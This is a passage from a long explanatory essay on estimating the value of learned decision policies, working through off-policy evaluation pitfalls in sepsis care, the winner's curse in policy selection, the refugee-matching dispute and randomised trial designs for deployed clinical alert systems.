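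One such error arises when doctors act on something the records leave out. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) found that its learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. The researchers pointed out that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop trying to prolong life, and that the training data did not include these decisions.

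Suppose 100 critically ill patients look identical in the records, and vasopressors make no difference to whether they survive. The families of 20 patients decide to stop treatment, and all 20 die. The other 80 stay on vasopressors and half of them die, so total mortality is 60%. An estimate for "always give vasopressors" will use only the 80 who stayed on them and predict 50% mortality, which credits the policy with saving ten people it would not save. The propensity of 0.8 and the effective sample size of 80 both look acceptable, so neither would reveal the error. A doubly robust estimate will also be wrong, because neither the outcome model nor the propensities account for the families' decisions.

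The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by excluding patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within 24 hours. That should catch many of these cases, but it would miss those where clinicians decided to stop increasing the dose.

When the records omit some of the reasons for past decisions, the estimated value of a policy written in advance could be too high or too low. The estimate is more likely to be too high for a policy learned from those records, because such a policy adopts the treatments that the missing reasons made look good.

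Dividing time into blocks can create errors in the new policy's favour too. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied this with insulin in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Suppose a nurse sees a high glucose reading at 1 p.m. and raises the insulin dose at 2 p.m. If both fall in a single block from noon to 4 p.m., a standard way of preparing the data links the higher dose to the readings from before noon. The high reading then looks like a result of the insulin rather than the reason for it. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs in which a reading and the adjustment that followed it fell into the same block.

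The researchers then trained policies on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies. Because the simulator could run each policy, they could compare the policy's estimated value with its true value. All the policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. When the researchers applied a direct method to data in two- or four-hour blocks, it predicted that such policies would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the clinician. When they kept the original timing, the same method was reasonably accurate.

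The virtual patients were simpler than real ones, and their decision times were random, so the damage in a hospital could be smaller. But four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research, and the AI Clinician used them. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got their best and most stable results with blocks of one or two hours, although they also had to judge the policies from old records.

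### Newer policies and tests with doctors

The most prominent recent policy concerns vasopressin, a second drug that doctors can add when the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, isn't enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to start vasopressin and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, which would be a difference in mortality of about 5 percentage points at these hospitals' average rate.

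Deciding only whether to start vasopressin is a better-designed problem than choosing among 25 actions. Even so, the rule would have started vasopressin in at least 5,698 patients who never got it, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority who did.

The reward combined survival with blood pressure, blood tests, organ function and norepinephrine dose, so the 31 points also don't measure lives saved. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, and that small rewards could add up over many hours. About 20 reductions would offset a death. Since vasopressin can partly replace norepinephrine, starting it may add some of those points even if it saves nobody.

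Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for hidden confounding. In one, they tested whether following the rule appeared to affect something it could not, namely whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered time block. A patient's unrecorded severity would hardly affect that either, so a badly confounded study could still pass this check. The researchers concluded only that following the rule was associated with lower mortality, and a randomised trial would be needed to show causation.

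*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) follows an off-policy evaluation with an experiment on doctors. The model recommends one of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. In records of 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared in complex cases. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, for example, the model's policy scored 2.98 points lower, although the interval for the difference included zero (−6.24 to 1.38).

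Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases, and 228 American critical-care physicians then chose treatments with or without the model's help. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, though their advantage over unaided physicians could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one rather than following it exactly.

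The experts' ratings are a proxy for patients' outcomes, and we can't tell from six hard cases how the model would do on ordinary ones. But the experiment does show that the off-policy estimate was for the wrong policy. It was for a hospital where everyone follows the model's advice, whereas in a real hospital, doctors would see the advice and then decide. No estimator can fix this mismatch, because records from before the model existed contain no examples of doctors responding to its advice.

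Researchers rarely test learned policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of such policies in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three included a prospective trial in humans, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on old records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which the AI Clinician advised doctors on 24 patient scenarios, so the experiment measured what the doctors prescribed rather than whether patients survived.

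Language models haven't removed the difficulty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses one to help choose sepsis treatments, and warns that maximising the estimated value "drifts toward treatments the records cannot verify". Its policy assigns a probability to each treatment in a fixed list, so an analyst can at least calculate the weights. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting an interval when a policy recommends actions that the data don't support, and states that scores on its sepsis benchmark are not clinical evidence.

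### Making logged data usable

Unlike doctors, software can record its own propensities exactly. A support system that picks replies partly at random can save the probability of each reply when it chooses. If it sends reply B in 5% of 100,000 conversations, the operator can estimate the value of "always send B" from the 5,000 conversations that received it, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points.

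In medicine, Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, which can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose a new policy changes only the first dose for 1,000 of 4,000 patients, and otherwise makes each choice as often as doctors do. If doctors already gave the new dose to 200 of the 1,000, those 200 each have a weight of 5, the other 800 have 0, and the remaining 3,000 patients have 1. The effective sample size is 4,000² ÷ (3,000 + 200 × 25), or 2,000, compared with the 25 patients who matched the fully rewritten policy.

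Gottesman and colleagues also advise analysts to check how the weights are distributed before trusting the estimate, and to ask clinicians whether the recommendations make sense. A report should therefore give the effective sample size next to the estimated value, and translate that value into deaths or solved problems so that readers can notice if it is impossible. For the policy that changes only the first dose, the analyst would still have to find out why doctors chose that dose for those 200 patients and not the other 800.

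## Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Operators usually estimate the value of several policies and deploy the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high, even if each policy's estimate would match its true value on average over many repetitions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

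### How fair estimates produce an inflated winner

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a support agent on 600 customers each, and every version really solves 60% of problems. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Any one version's measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is too low only if all ten are, which happens about once in 1,000 times. On average, the winner's measured rate will be about 63%, but it will still solve 60% of problems after launch.

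In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated this bias for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. If each estimate has a standard error of s, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85s on average, the highest of ten by 1.54s, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5s. A company that tested a hundred versions would therefore expect its winner to show 65%.

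The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ winner's estimate − best option's true value

winner's estimate − best option's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

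The first line holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. The last difference averages zero because every estimate is fair. So the winner's estimate is, on average, either too high or exactly right.

The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better, because the operator will then usually pick that option despite the noise in the estimates. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures from a faulty simulation, shows that the bias shrinks more slowly than their 2006 paper reported. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors rather than 0.22.

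In that example, the operator picks the truly best option 73% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate is still sensible. The mistake is to report that estimate as the expected result.

Errors that all the options share don't add to the selection bias, because they don't affect which option is chosen. The AI Clinician's policy was chosen from 500 candidates. If the errors in their estimates were independent, the bias would be about three times the standard error of each estimate. But the candidates were learned from the same records and probably shared many errors, so the bias would have been smaller.

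### A/B tests and Q-learning

In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a product to some randomly chosen users and a new version to others. It often launches the new version only if the improvement is statistically significant, and this filter favors results inflated by chance, even when each test has only one new version.

Suppose each new version raises the share of visitors who buy by 0.1 percentage points, and each test has a standard error of 0.1. An estimate must reach about 0.2 to be significant, which will happen in about 17 of 100 tests. The average estimated gain in those 17 will be 0.25 points. If the company adds up those estimates, it will claim a total gain of about 4 points, when the true total is 1.7.

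Q-learning, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm, has the same bias. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the actions available next. That highest estimate is too high on average, and the algorithm passes the excess back to earlier decisions. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it. This removes the overestimation but can produce values that are too low.

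### When a model chooses the policy and then values it

In an A/B test, each version's success rate is a plain average, so it is a fair estimate before anyone picks a winner. Many AI systems instead use a model's predictions to choose a different action for each person, and few people in the records will have received exactly the recommended action. Analysts often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, which is called the direct method of off-policy evaluation.

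In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) measured how common this is. They searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and they read these and kept 55. All but two of the 55 valued their policies with a predictive model, and 35 used the same model that was used to choose the policy. Only nine of the 53 reported a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the nine accounted for an optimiser having picked the policy. The survey shows how widespread the method is, but it can't show how many of the reported gains were false.

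Authors who defended the method mostly pointed to their model's accuracy or stability. A careful analyst could offer four assurances at once:

- The model predicts new cases accurately and gives similar answers when refitted.
- Past decisions were random.
- The model family is rich enough to include the truth.
- One part of the data chose the policy, and a separate model trained on another part valued it.

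The last of these, sample splitting, works for the ten support agents because a version that was lucky with one set of customers is no more likely than the others to be lucky with the next. But Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which all four assurances hold and the gain is still imaginary.

To put numbers on it, suppose refugees can go to city A or city B. Each has a score x, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A refugee's outcome is 10x plus random noise in either city, so the choice of city makes no difference. In the past, a lottery sent 99% of refugees to B. The analyst fits this model:

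predicted outcome = c1 × x + c2 × x × (1 in city B, 0 in city A)

The true values are 10 for c1 and 0 for c2. But almost everyone went to B, and for them any pair of numbers that adds up to 10 fits equally well. To stabilize the estimates, the analyst uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to c1² + c2². That sum is 100 for the true values and 50 if both numbers are 5, so the fitted values will both be close to 5.

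| | True outcome in either city | Predicted in B | Predicted in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee with x = 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Refugee with x = −1 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

The prediction errors for city A average to zero across all refugees. But the policy sends people with a positive x to B, where the predictions are right, and people with a negative x to A, where the predictions for them are too high. The predicted gain over sending everyone to B is about 2 points per refugee, but the true gain is zero.

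The model accounts for 99.75% of the predictable variation in past outcomes, because its errors affect only the 1% of refugees who went to A. Sample splitting removes errors that come from luck, but it doesn't help here because the penalty divides the 10 in the same way in every part of the data, so the second model has the same error as the first. With enough refugees in A, the data would outweigh the penalty and the false gain would disappear.

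Importance weighting would avoid the error, since it would use the actual outcomes of refugees with a negative x who went to A. However, only about 5 in every 1,000 records would be for such refugees.

### The refugee-matching dispute

The example resembles a real system. The Immigration Policy Lab, based at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed an algorithm that recommends where to settle refugees so that more of them find work. A flier from the lab (Immigration Policy Lab, 2019) stated that tests on historical data showed the algorithm could raise employment by 40–70% among refugees in the United States and asylum seekers in Switzerland.

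Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American setting, with 43 locations and realistic distributions of age, education and country of origin. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the sum of one part that depended on the person and another that depended on the location. Every location filled all its places, so every assignment gave the same expected number of refugees in work. For example, if two people contribute 10 and 30 percentage points and two cities contribute 5 and 25, the chances add up to 70 points whoever goes to which city.

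The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these refugees and used them to assign another 1,000. With boosted decision trees, the type of model in the original study, the standard method showed false employment gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. When the researchers valued the policy using models refitted to resampled data, the trees' false gain shrank but remained large.

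Bastani and colleagues conclude only that this method of evaluation would show a large gain from refugee matching whether or not one existed. They sent their criticism to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it, and the researchers replied in May. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-estimated the American gains with importance weighting, which uses no outcome model, and with doubly robust methods. Caseworkers had assigned these refugees in a way that seemed unrelated to their job prospects, so past assignments were close to random.

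They ran ten analyses, varying the data, the assignment method, the propensity calculation, and whether they pooled small locations. The table shows four of them. Gains are in percentage points over an actual employment rate of about 34%, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Analysis | Model's own estimate | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
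| Original data, small locations pooled, estimated propensities | 12.5 | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) |
| Updated data | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Updated data, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

In six of the ten analyses, weighting gave a larger gain than the model had predicted, which would be unlikely if the model's predictions were badly inflated. The simulation may also exaggerate the problem for this system. Its false gain of about 60% is larger than the 39% gain that the original model predicted for real refugees, so the simulated models probably overfitted more.

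But the ten analyses are far from independent, because both datasets consist largely of refugees who arrived in 2016. Four of the ten weighting-only intervals include zero, and most are wide enough to include both the model's estimate and a gain half that size. Bansak and colleagues write in their introduction that the results demonstrate that the winner's curse did not drive the original findings. Their later statement that they found no evidence of it is closer to what such wide intervals can support. A real gain seems likely, but it could be anywhere from a few points to more than twenty.

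They suggest that their models' predictions may even have been too conservative, because techniques that prevent overfitting tend to pull predictions towards the average and so understate how good the best matches are. In the two-city example, a similar technique produces a false difference between the cities. Since either error can happen, knowing the type of model is no substitute for checking its predictions against actual outcomes.

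A better check is under way in Switzerland. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the country has been testing the algorithm in a large randomised trial since 2020, with employment after three years as the target. No results seem to have appeared yet.

### Fresh data and importance weighting

The most reliable fix is to learn the policy from one set of records and use importance weighting to estimate its value on another. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right, but it can be very imprecise. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 test refugees would happen to have gone where the algorithm would send them. An employment rate near 34%, measured on 23 people, has a margin of error of about 19 points. A test set would need roughly 30,000 refugees for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

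Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. About 30,000 records are enough to train a model that passes every standard check, but if most of them go into training, too few remain to test the policy. The model's estimate of the policy's success is then precise but may be badly biased, and an unbiased estimate from the remaining records is too noisy to reveal the bias.

Estimating the propensities adds another source of error. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested several estimators on simulated logs. Pure weighting was off by more than 10% in about 6% of settings when it used exact propensities, and in between 37% and 63% of settings when it used estimated ones. The doubly robust estimates barely changed when the propensities were estimated. The past policies in these logs were unusually hard to reconstruct, however.

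The bias also returns if the operator uses the test set to choose a policy, for example by scoring ten policies on it and reporting the winner's score.

### Learning a policy that a test can confirm

Another approach is to plan for the evaluation while learning the policy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) look for policies with both a large expected gain and a high expected z-score (the estimated gain divided by its standard error). A z-score above 1.96 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

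For example, a shop has sent an offer to a random half of its 200 customers, and the offer raises every customer's spending by $2. Half of the customers spend regularly, with a standard deviation of $5, and the rest spend erratically, with a standard deviation of $20. Assume that the analyst centres each customer's spending on the midpoint between its expected values with and without the offer. The paper's formulas then give these results:

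| | Offer to everyone | Policy with the highest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers who get the offer | 100% | 100% |
| Erratic customers who get the offer | 100% | 53% |
| Expected gain per customer | $1.00 | $0.53 |
| Expected z-score | 0.97 | 2.06 |

The cautious policy leaves the erratic customers almost as they were, at 53% instead of 50%, so their noisy spending hardly affects the comparison. This policy is about twice as easy to confirm but gives up almost half of the gain. In general, the policy with the highest expected z-score differs only slightly from the old one, and any policy with a larger expected gain is harder to confirm.

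The calculation requires each customer's expected spending and its variability, which in practice come from a model. If that model is wrong, the policy may be a poor choice, but the test on fresh data will still be fair. An operator who reports only the policies that pass will overstate their gains, for the same reason that the company with 100 A/B tests does.

### Pessimism and shrinkage

A pessimistic method ranks policies by a low estimate of their value instead of the most likely one. Suppose policy A solved 28 of 40 cases (70%) and policy B solved 1,320 of 2,000 (66%). Subtracting two standard errors gives about 56% for A and 64% for B, so the operator chooses B. Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to sequences of decisions by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records.

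This prevents a policy from winning because of a few lucky cases, but it favours whatever the old system did most often. If A really solves 70% of cases, the operator loses four points and won't find out without further trials of A. The subtraction also accounts only for random error, not for confounding.

Shrinkage, the remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend, moves every estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand:

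shrunk estimate = prior average + k × (estimate − prior average)

k = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + s²)

The best-looking policy tends to disappoint because of regression to the mean. Suppose the true success rates of support agents vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Then k, the fraction of an agent's measured lead over the average that is expected to be real, is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. A winner that measured 64% therefore gets a shrunk estimate of 60.8%. If the assumptions are right, picking the winner doesn't bias this estimate, so the operator doesn't have to set any data aside.

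However, the answer depends on the assumptions. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, k would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 63.2%. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for these distributions. A hierarchical model estimates the spread from the options themselves, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis. With only ten options, though, the estimated spread will be rough.

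In the two-city example, shrinking the estimates with a ridge penalty of the right size amounts to assuming that c1 and c2 come from the same distribution, centred on zero. Across many pairs of cities where that is true, predicted gains like the example's 2 points would be right on average. But for a pair where the choice of city makes no difference, the whole predicted gain is an error. Bansak and colleagues similarly say that the predictions of one of their own models remain fair after selection if its prior assumptions are reasonable.

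### Correcting the estimate or changing the question

Li's benchmark, published in August, covers a common type of policy that treats the k cases with the highest scores, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Operators often learn such a policy from a log and then use the same log to estimate its value. In eight simulations where Li knew the policy's true value, the doubly robust estimate was 6% to 39% too high. On data from three real randomised trials it was not too high, so reusing the data doesn't always cause a noticeable bias.

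A popular fix, called cross-fitting, keeps the policy but trains the outcome model on cases other than the ones it predicts. In all eight simulations, this increased the error by 16% to 36%. To see how this can happen, suppose a rule selects 100 customers who would spend an average of $10 each if they got an offer. In the log, a random 50 of them got the offer and happened to spend an average of $14 each, which is partly why the rule selected customers like them.

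An outcome model trained on the same log has absorbed some of this luck. It might predict $12 for the 50 who got the offer and $11 for the others. The doubly robust estimate gives each of the 50 a weight of 2:

(50 × (12 + 2 × (14 − 12)) + 50 × 11) ÷ 100 = $13.50

A model trained on other customers correctly predicts $10 for everyone, so the correction adds back all of the luck:

(50 × (10 + 2 × (14 − 10)) + 50 × 10) ÷ 100 = $14.00

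The better outcome model gives the worse estimate, because the bias comes from choosing the policy on the same data.

Splitting the data at the level of the policy deals with that cause. The analyst might divide the log into fifths, learn a policy from four of them, estimate its value on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has been used for testing. In Li's eight simulations, this reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. Seven of the eight used the same set of infants' characteristics with different simulated outcomes, so the range is weak evidence of how well the method would work in other populations.

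The result is also an average over five rules, each learned from 80% of the data, whereas the operator will probably deploy a sixth rule learned from all of it. The estimate therefore measures how well this way of learning rules tends to work, and the deployed rule could be better or worse. In the two simulations where Li compared the estimate with the true value of the full-data rule, the error was still 89% and 69% smaller than with the ordinary estimate, so the difference between the rules mattered little there.

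Li advises operators to decide whether to split the data based on where it came from, rather than try to detect the bias. If the policy was learned from the same outcomes that will be used to estimate its value, they should split the data at the level of the policy. If it was learned from separate data, an ordinary doubly robust estimate doesn't have this bias.

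## Randomised designs for measuring a deployed system's effect

Splitting the data removes the bias from choosing a policy that did well by luck, but it can't recover reasons for past decisions that the log leaves out. An operator who assigns the intervention at random doesn't need those reasons to estimate its effect.

The baseline, m0, is then the average outcome among the cases that chance left without the intervention. A coin flip doesn't depend on how ill a patient is or how hard a customer's problem is, so on average

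E(Y(0) | assigned to the system) = E(Y(0) | assigned to go without)

Random assignment makes the baseline error zero on average over many repetitions of the trial. In a single trial the groups will still differ by chance, and the confidence interval shows how much this might affect the estimate. Random assignment doesn't reduce scoring error, so outcomes that require judgement still need graders who don't know which cases had the intervention.

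In the hypothetical hospital, doctors gave a treatment mainly to the sickest patients. The treatment prevented a quarter of deaths, but the raw figures made it look deadly. If half of all patients have the severe form and a coin flip decides who gets treated, about half of each group will be severely ill. Mortality will be about 25% without the treatment and 18.75% with it, correctly showing a benefit of 6.25 points for these patients. The doctors' own patients gained more, 8.5 points, because more of them were severely ill. An operator who wants to measure the effect on the treated should therefore let the system select its cases first, then flip a coin to decide which of them receive the intervention.

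### What to randomise and whom to count

A trial has to randomise who has access to the system, because nobody can randomise how staff respond to it. In the TREWS study, clinicians chose how promptly to confirm each alert. A trial would have randomised whether the alert appeared.

After randomisation, analysis by assignment, or "intention to treat", compares everyone assigned to the system with everyone assigned to go without it, whatever happened next. Suppose an alert has no effect, and 15% of patients die in each group of 1,000. Staff act on the alerts for 600 patients, mostly in clear-cut cases, and 12% of those patients die, compared with 19.5% of the 400 whose alerts staff ignore. Comparing the full groups correctly shows no effect. Comparing only the 600 with the control group shows a false benefit of 3 percentage points, despite the randomisation. Analysis by assignment therefore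 measures the effect of providing the system, including the times when staff ignore it.

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) set strict rules of this kind for SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. If the alert broke down on a ward assigned to it, the ward's patients still counted as having it. Patients who moved between wards counted as part of their first ward.

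Excluding patients after randomisation can weaken the comparison. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury at a hospital in Nanjing, in which researchers randomised 4,536 patients but analysed only 2,208. The software couldn't recognise every ineligible patient, so the researchers later removed those it had missed. Removing patients for something that predates randomisation, such as a kidney transplant, is harmless. But the researchers also required a timely alert and a stay of more than 24 hours, which events after randomisation could affect. The remaining groups looked similar, but randomisation no longer guaranteed that they were.

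### How many cases a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual approximation is

cases per group = 7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the rates without and with the system. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the conventional threshold for significance and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Mortality without the system | Mortality with it | Patients per group |
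|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 680 |
| 15% | 13% | 4,720 |
| 15% | 14% | 19,460 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. If a fall in mortality from 15% to 13% depends on staff acting on every alert and they ignore half of them, the fall shrinks to about one percentage point, and the hospital needs the sample size in the third row of the table instead of the second. Even the second row's sample size is about 9,440 patients, which would take a hospital with 200 flagged patients a month almost four years to enrol. Most hospitals can measure an effect on mortality only by running a trial jointly with other hospitals.

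### A permanent holdout group

A holdout group is a set of cases chosen at random to go without the system while all the others get it. Suppose an operator holds out 5,000 of 100,000 customers. Comparing them with the other 95,000 is as precise as a trial with 9,500 in each group, because precision depends mainly on the smaller group. Fewer customers go without the system than in that trial, and if the operator keeps the holdout running, it can also see whether the effect is fading.

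The comparison becomes misleading if the operator stops counting people who leave. If customers without the assistant cancel more often, those who remain in the holdout will be unusually satisfied, and the assistant will look less useful than it is. Staff can also undermine the holdout by learning which warning signs the system uses and applying them to everyone.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large a holdout should be when its purpose is to retrain a risk score. Outcomes in the holdout don't reflect the score's own influence, so they can't produce the predictions that swing between high and low. The researchers stress that the operator has to create this group deliberately. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. The total cost is

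total cost = k1 × n + k2(n) × (N − n)

where n is the size of the holdout, N is the number of people, k1 is the average cost for a person without a score, and k2(n) is the average cost for a person with a score trained on n people. A larger holdout leaves more people without help but gives everybody else a better score.

Suppose there are 400,000 people, and a score trained on unlimited data would prevent 4 cases of an illness per 1,000 people. A score trained on n people would prevent 1/n fewer cases per person.

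| Holdout size | Extra cases in the holdout | Extra cases from a less accurate score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 39 | 79 |
| 15,000 | 60 | 26 | 86 |

The best holdout size is about 10,000 people. A holdout that is 5,000 too small causes 20 additional cases, while one that is 5,000 too large causes only 7. This difference illustrates why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. With this kind of learning curve, the best size grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so each person is half as likely to be in it.

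The researchers applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A more flexible method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 against 8,172), so small changes in holdout size make little difference near the optimum. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data.

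A holdout large enough for retraining may be too small to measure the system's effect. If the score cuts the rate of an illness from 2.4% to 2.0%, a holdout of 10,000 has only about a 73% chance of detecting the difference.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, the system computes and logs its alerts but doesn't show them to anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets a hospital test a model's accuracy on its own patients and estimate how many alerts staff would get. Silent mode can't show whether the alerts would improve outcomes, because nobody responds to them. Silent testing practices vary widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for such tests.

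Silent mode is much more useful when the operator randomises who sees the alerts, because silent mode then identifies the control patients who would have triggered one. Suppose a system flags 15% of patients, and its alerts reduce their mortality from 15% to 13%. The other 85% have a mortality of 2% either way. Comparing only flagged patients requires about 31,500 patients per group, of whom 4,720 are flagged. Comparing all patients requires about 64,000 per group, because the unflagged patients add noise but no effect.

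This shortcut fails if visible alerts change who gets flagged. Nurses who know that a certain reading triggers an alert might take that reading more or less often. It is safest to compare patients using each one's first alert and to check that the system flags a similar share of each group.

If the operator switches the alerts from silent to visible everywhere on the same day, it can only compare results before and after the switch. The operator needs some places where the alerts stay hidden for longer.

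### Stepped rollout and the SCREEN trial

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system and a random draw decides when each one gets it. This suits organisations that can train only a few sites at a time. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) argues that the order has to be random. Managers might otherwise start with the keenest or best-staffed sites.

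The design's weakness is that cases with the system come from later dates, on average, than cases without it. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) write in *Reflection on modern methods* that the design therefore "induces a confounder by design". With nine groups of wards and ten two-month periods, the average ward-period with the system comes about seven months after the average one without it. If mortality is falling by 0.1 points every two months for other reasons, the raw comparison will show a false benefit of almost 0.4 points. The analyst has to model the trend, and the model may be wrong. Hemming and Taljaard therefore prefer, where feasible, a trial in which half the sites have the system and half don't over the same period.

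SCREEN used the stepped design in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert was a simple rule called qSOFA rather than machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. As Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, the alert ran silently on 45 wards, and the researchers made it visible on five more randomly chosen wards every two months. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, gives these figures for the 60,055 patients:

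| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| COVID-19 at admission | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Weakened immune system | 22.7% | 15.8% |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |

The raw death rates were almost the same with and without visible alerts. After adjustment, mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because the pandemic reached the hospitals as more wards were getting the alert, so the patients with visible alerts were sicker. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, and a different way of accounting for the pandemic might have given a different answer.

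The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. In the records used to plan the trial, patients with an alert accounted for about 48% of deaths. If the alert helped only those patients, it must have prevented almost a third of their deaths. Yet the share who got intravenous fluids within 12 hours rose only from 6.8% to 14.4%, and the share who had a lactate test from 10.3% to 14.2%. Closer attention from staff may have helped in ways these measures don't capture. The programme also included training, feedback and dashboards, so the estimate is for the whole programme, not the alert alone.

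After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher with the alert, and the odds of a *C. difficile* infection, a common complication of antibiotics, were 30% higher. SCREEN is evidence that a simple alert can save lives, and it is stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies of more sophisticated models, but it is less conclusive than "randomised trial of 60,000 patients" suggests.

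### Randomising each patient: the electrocardiogram trial

If software can show an alert for one patient and hide it for the next, the two groups come from the same wards and dates, so the analyst doesn't have to model a trend over time. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in Taiwan, with 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. A deep-learning model estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, physicians received the model's report and a warning if the risk was high.

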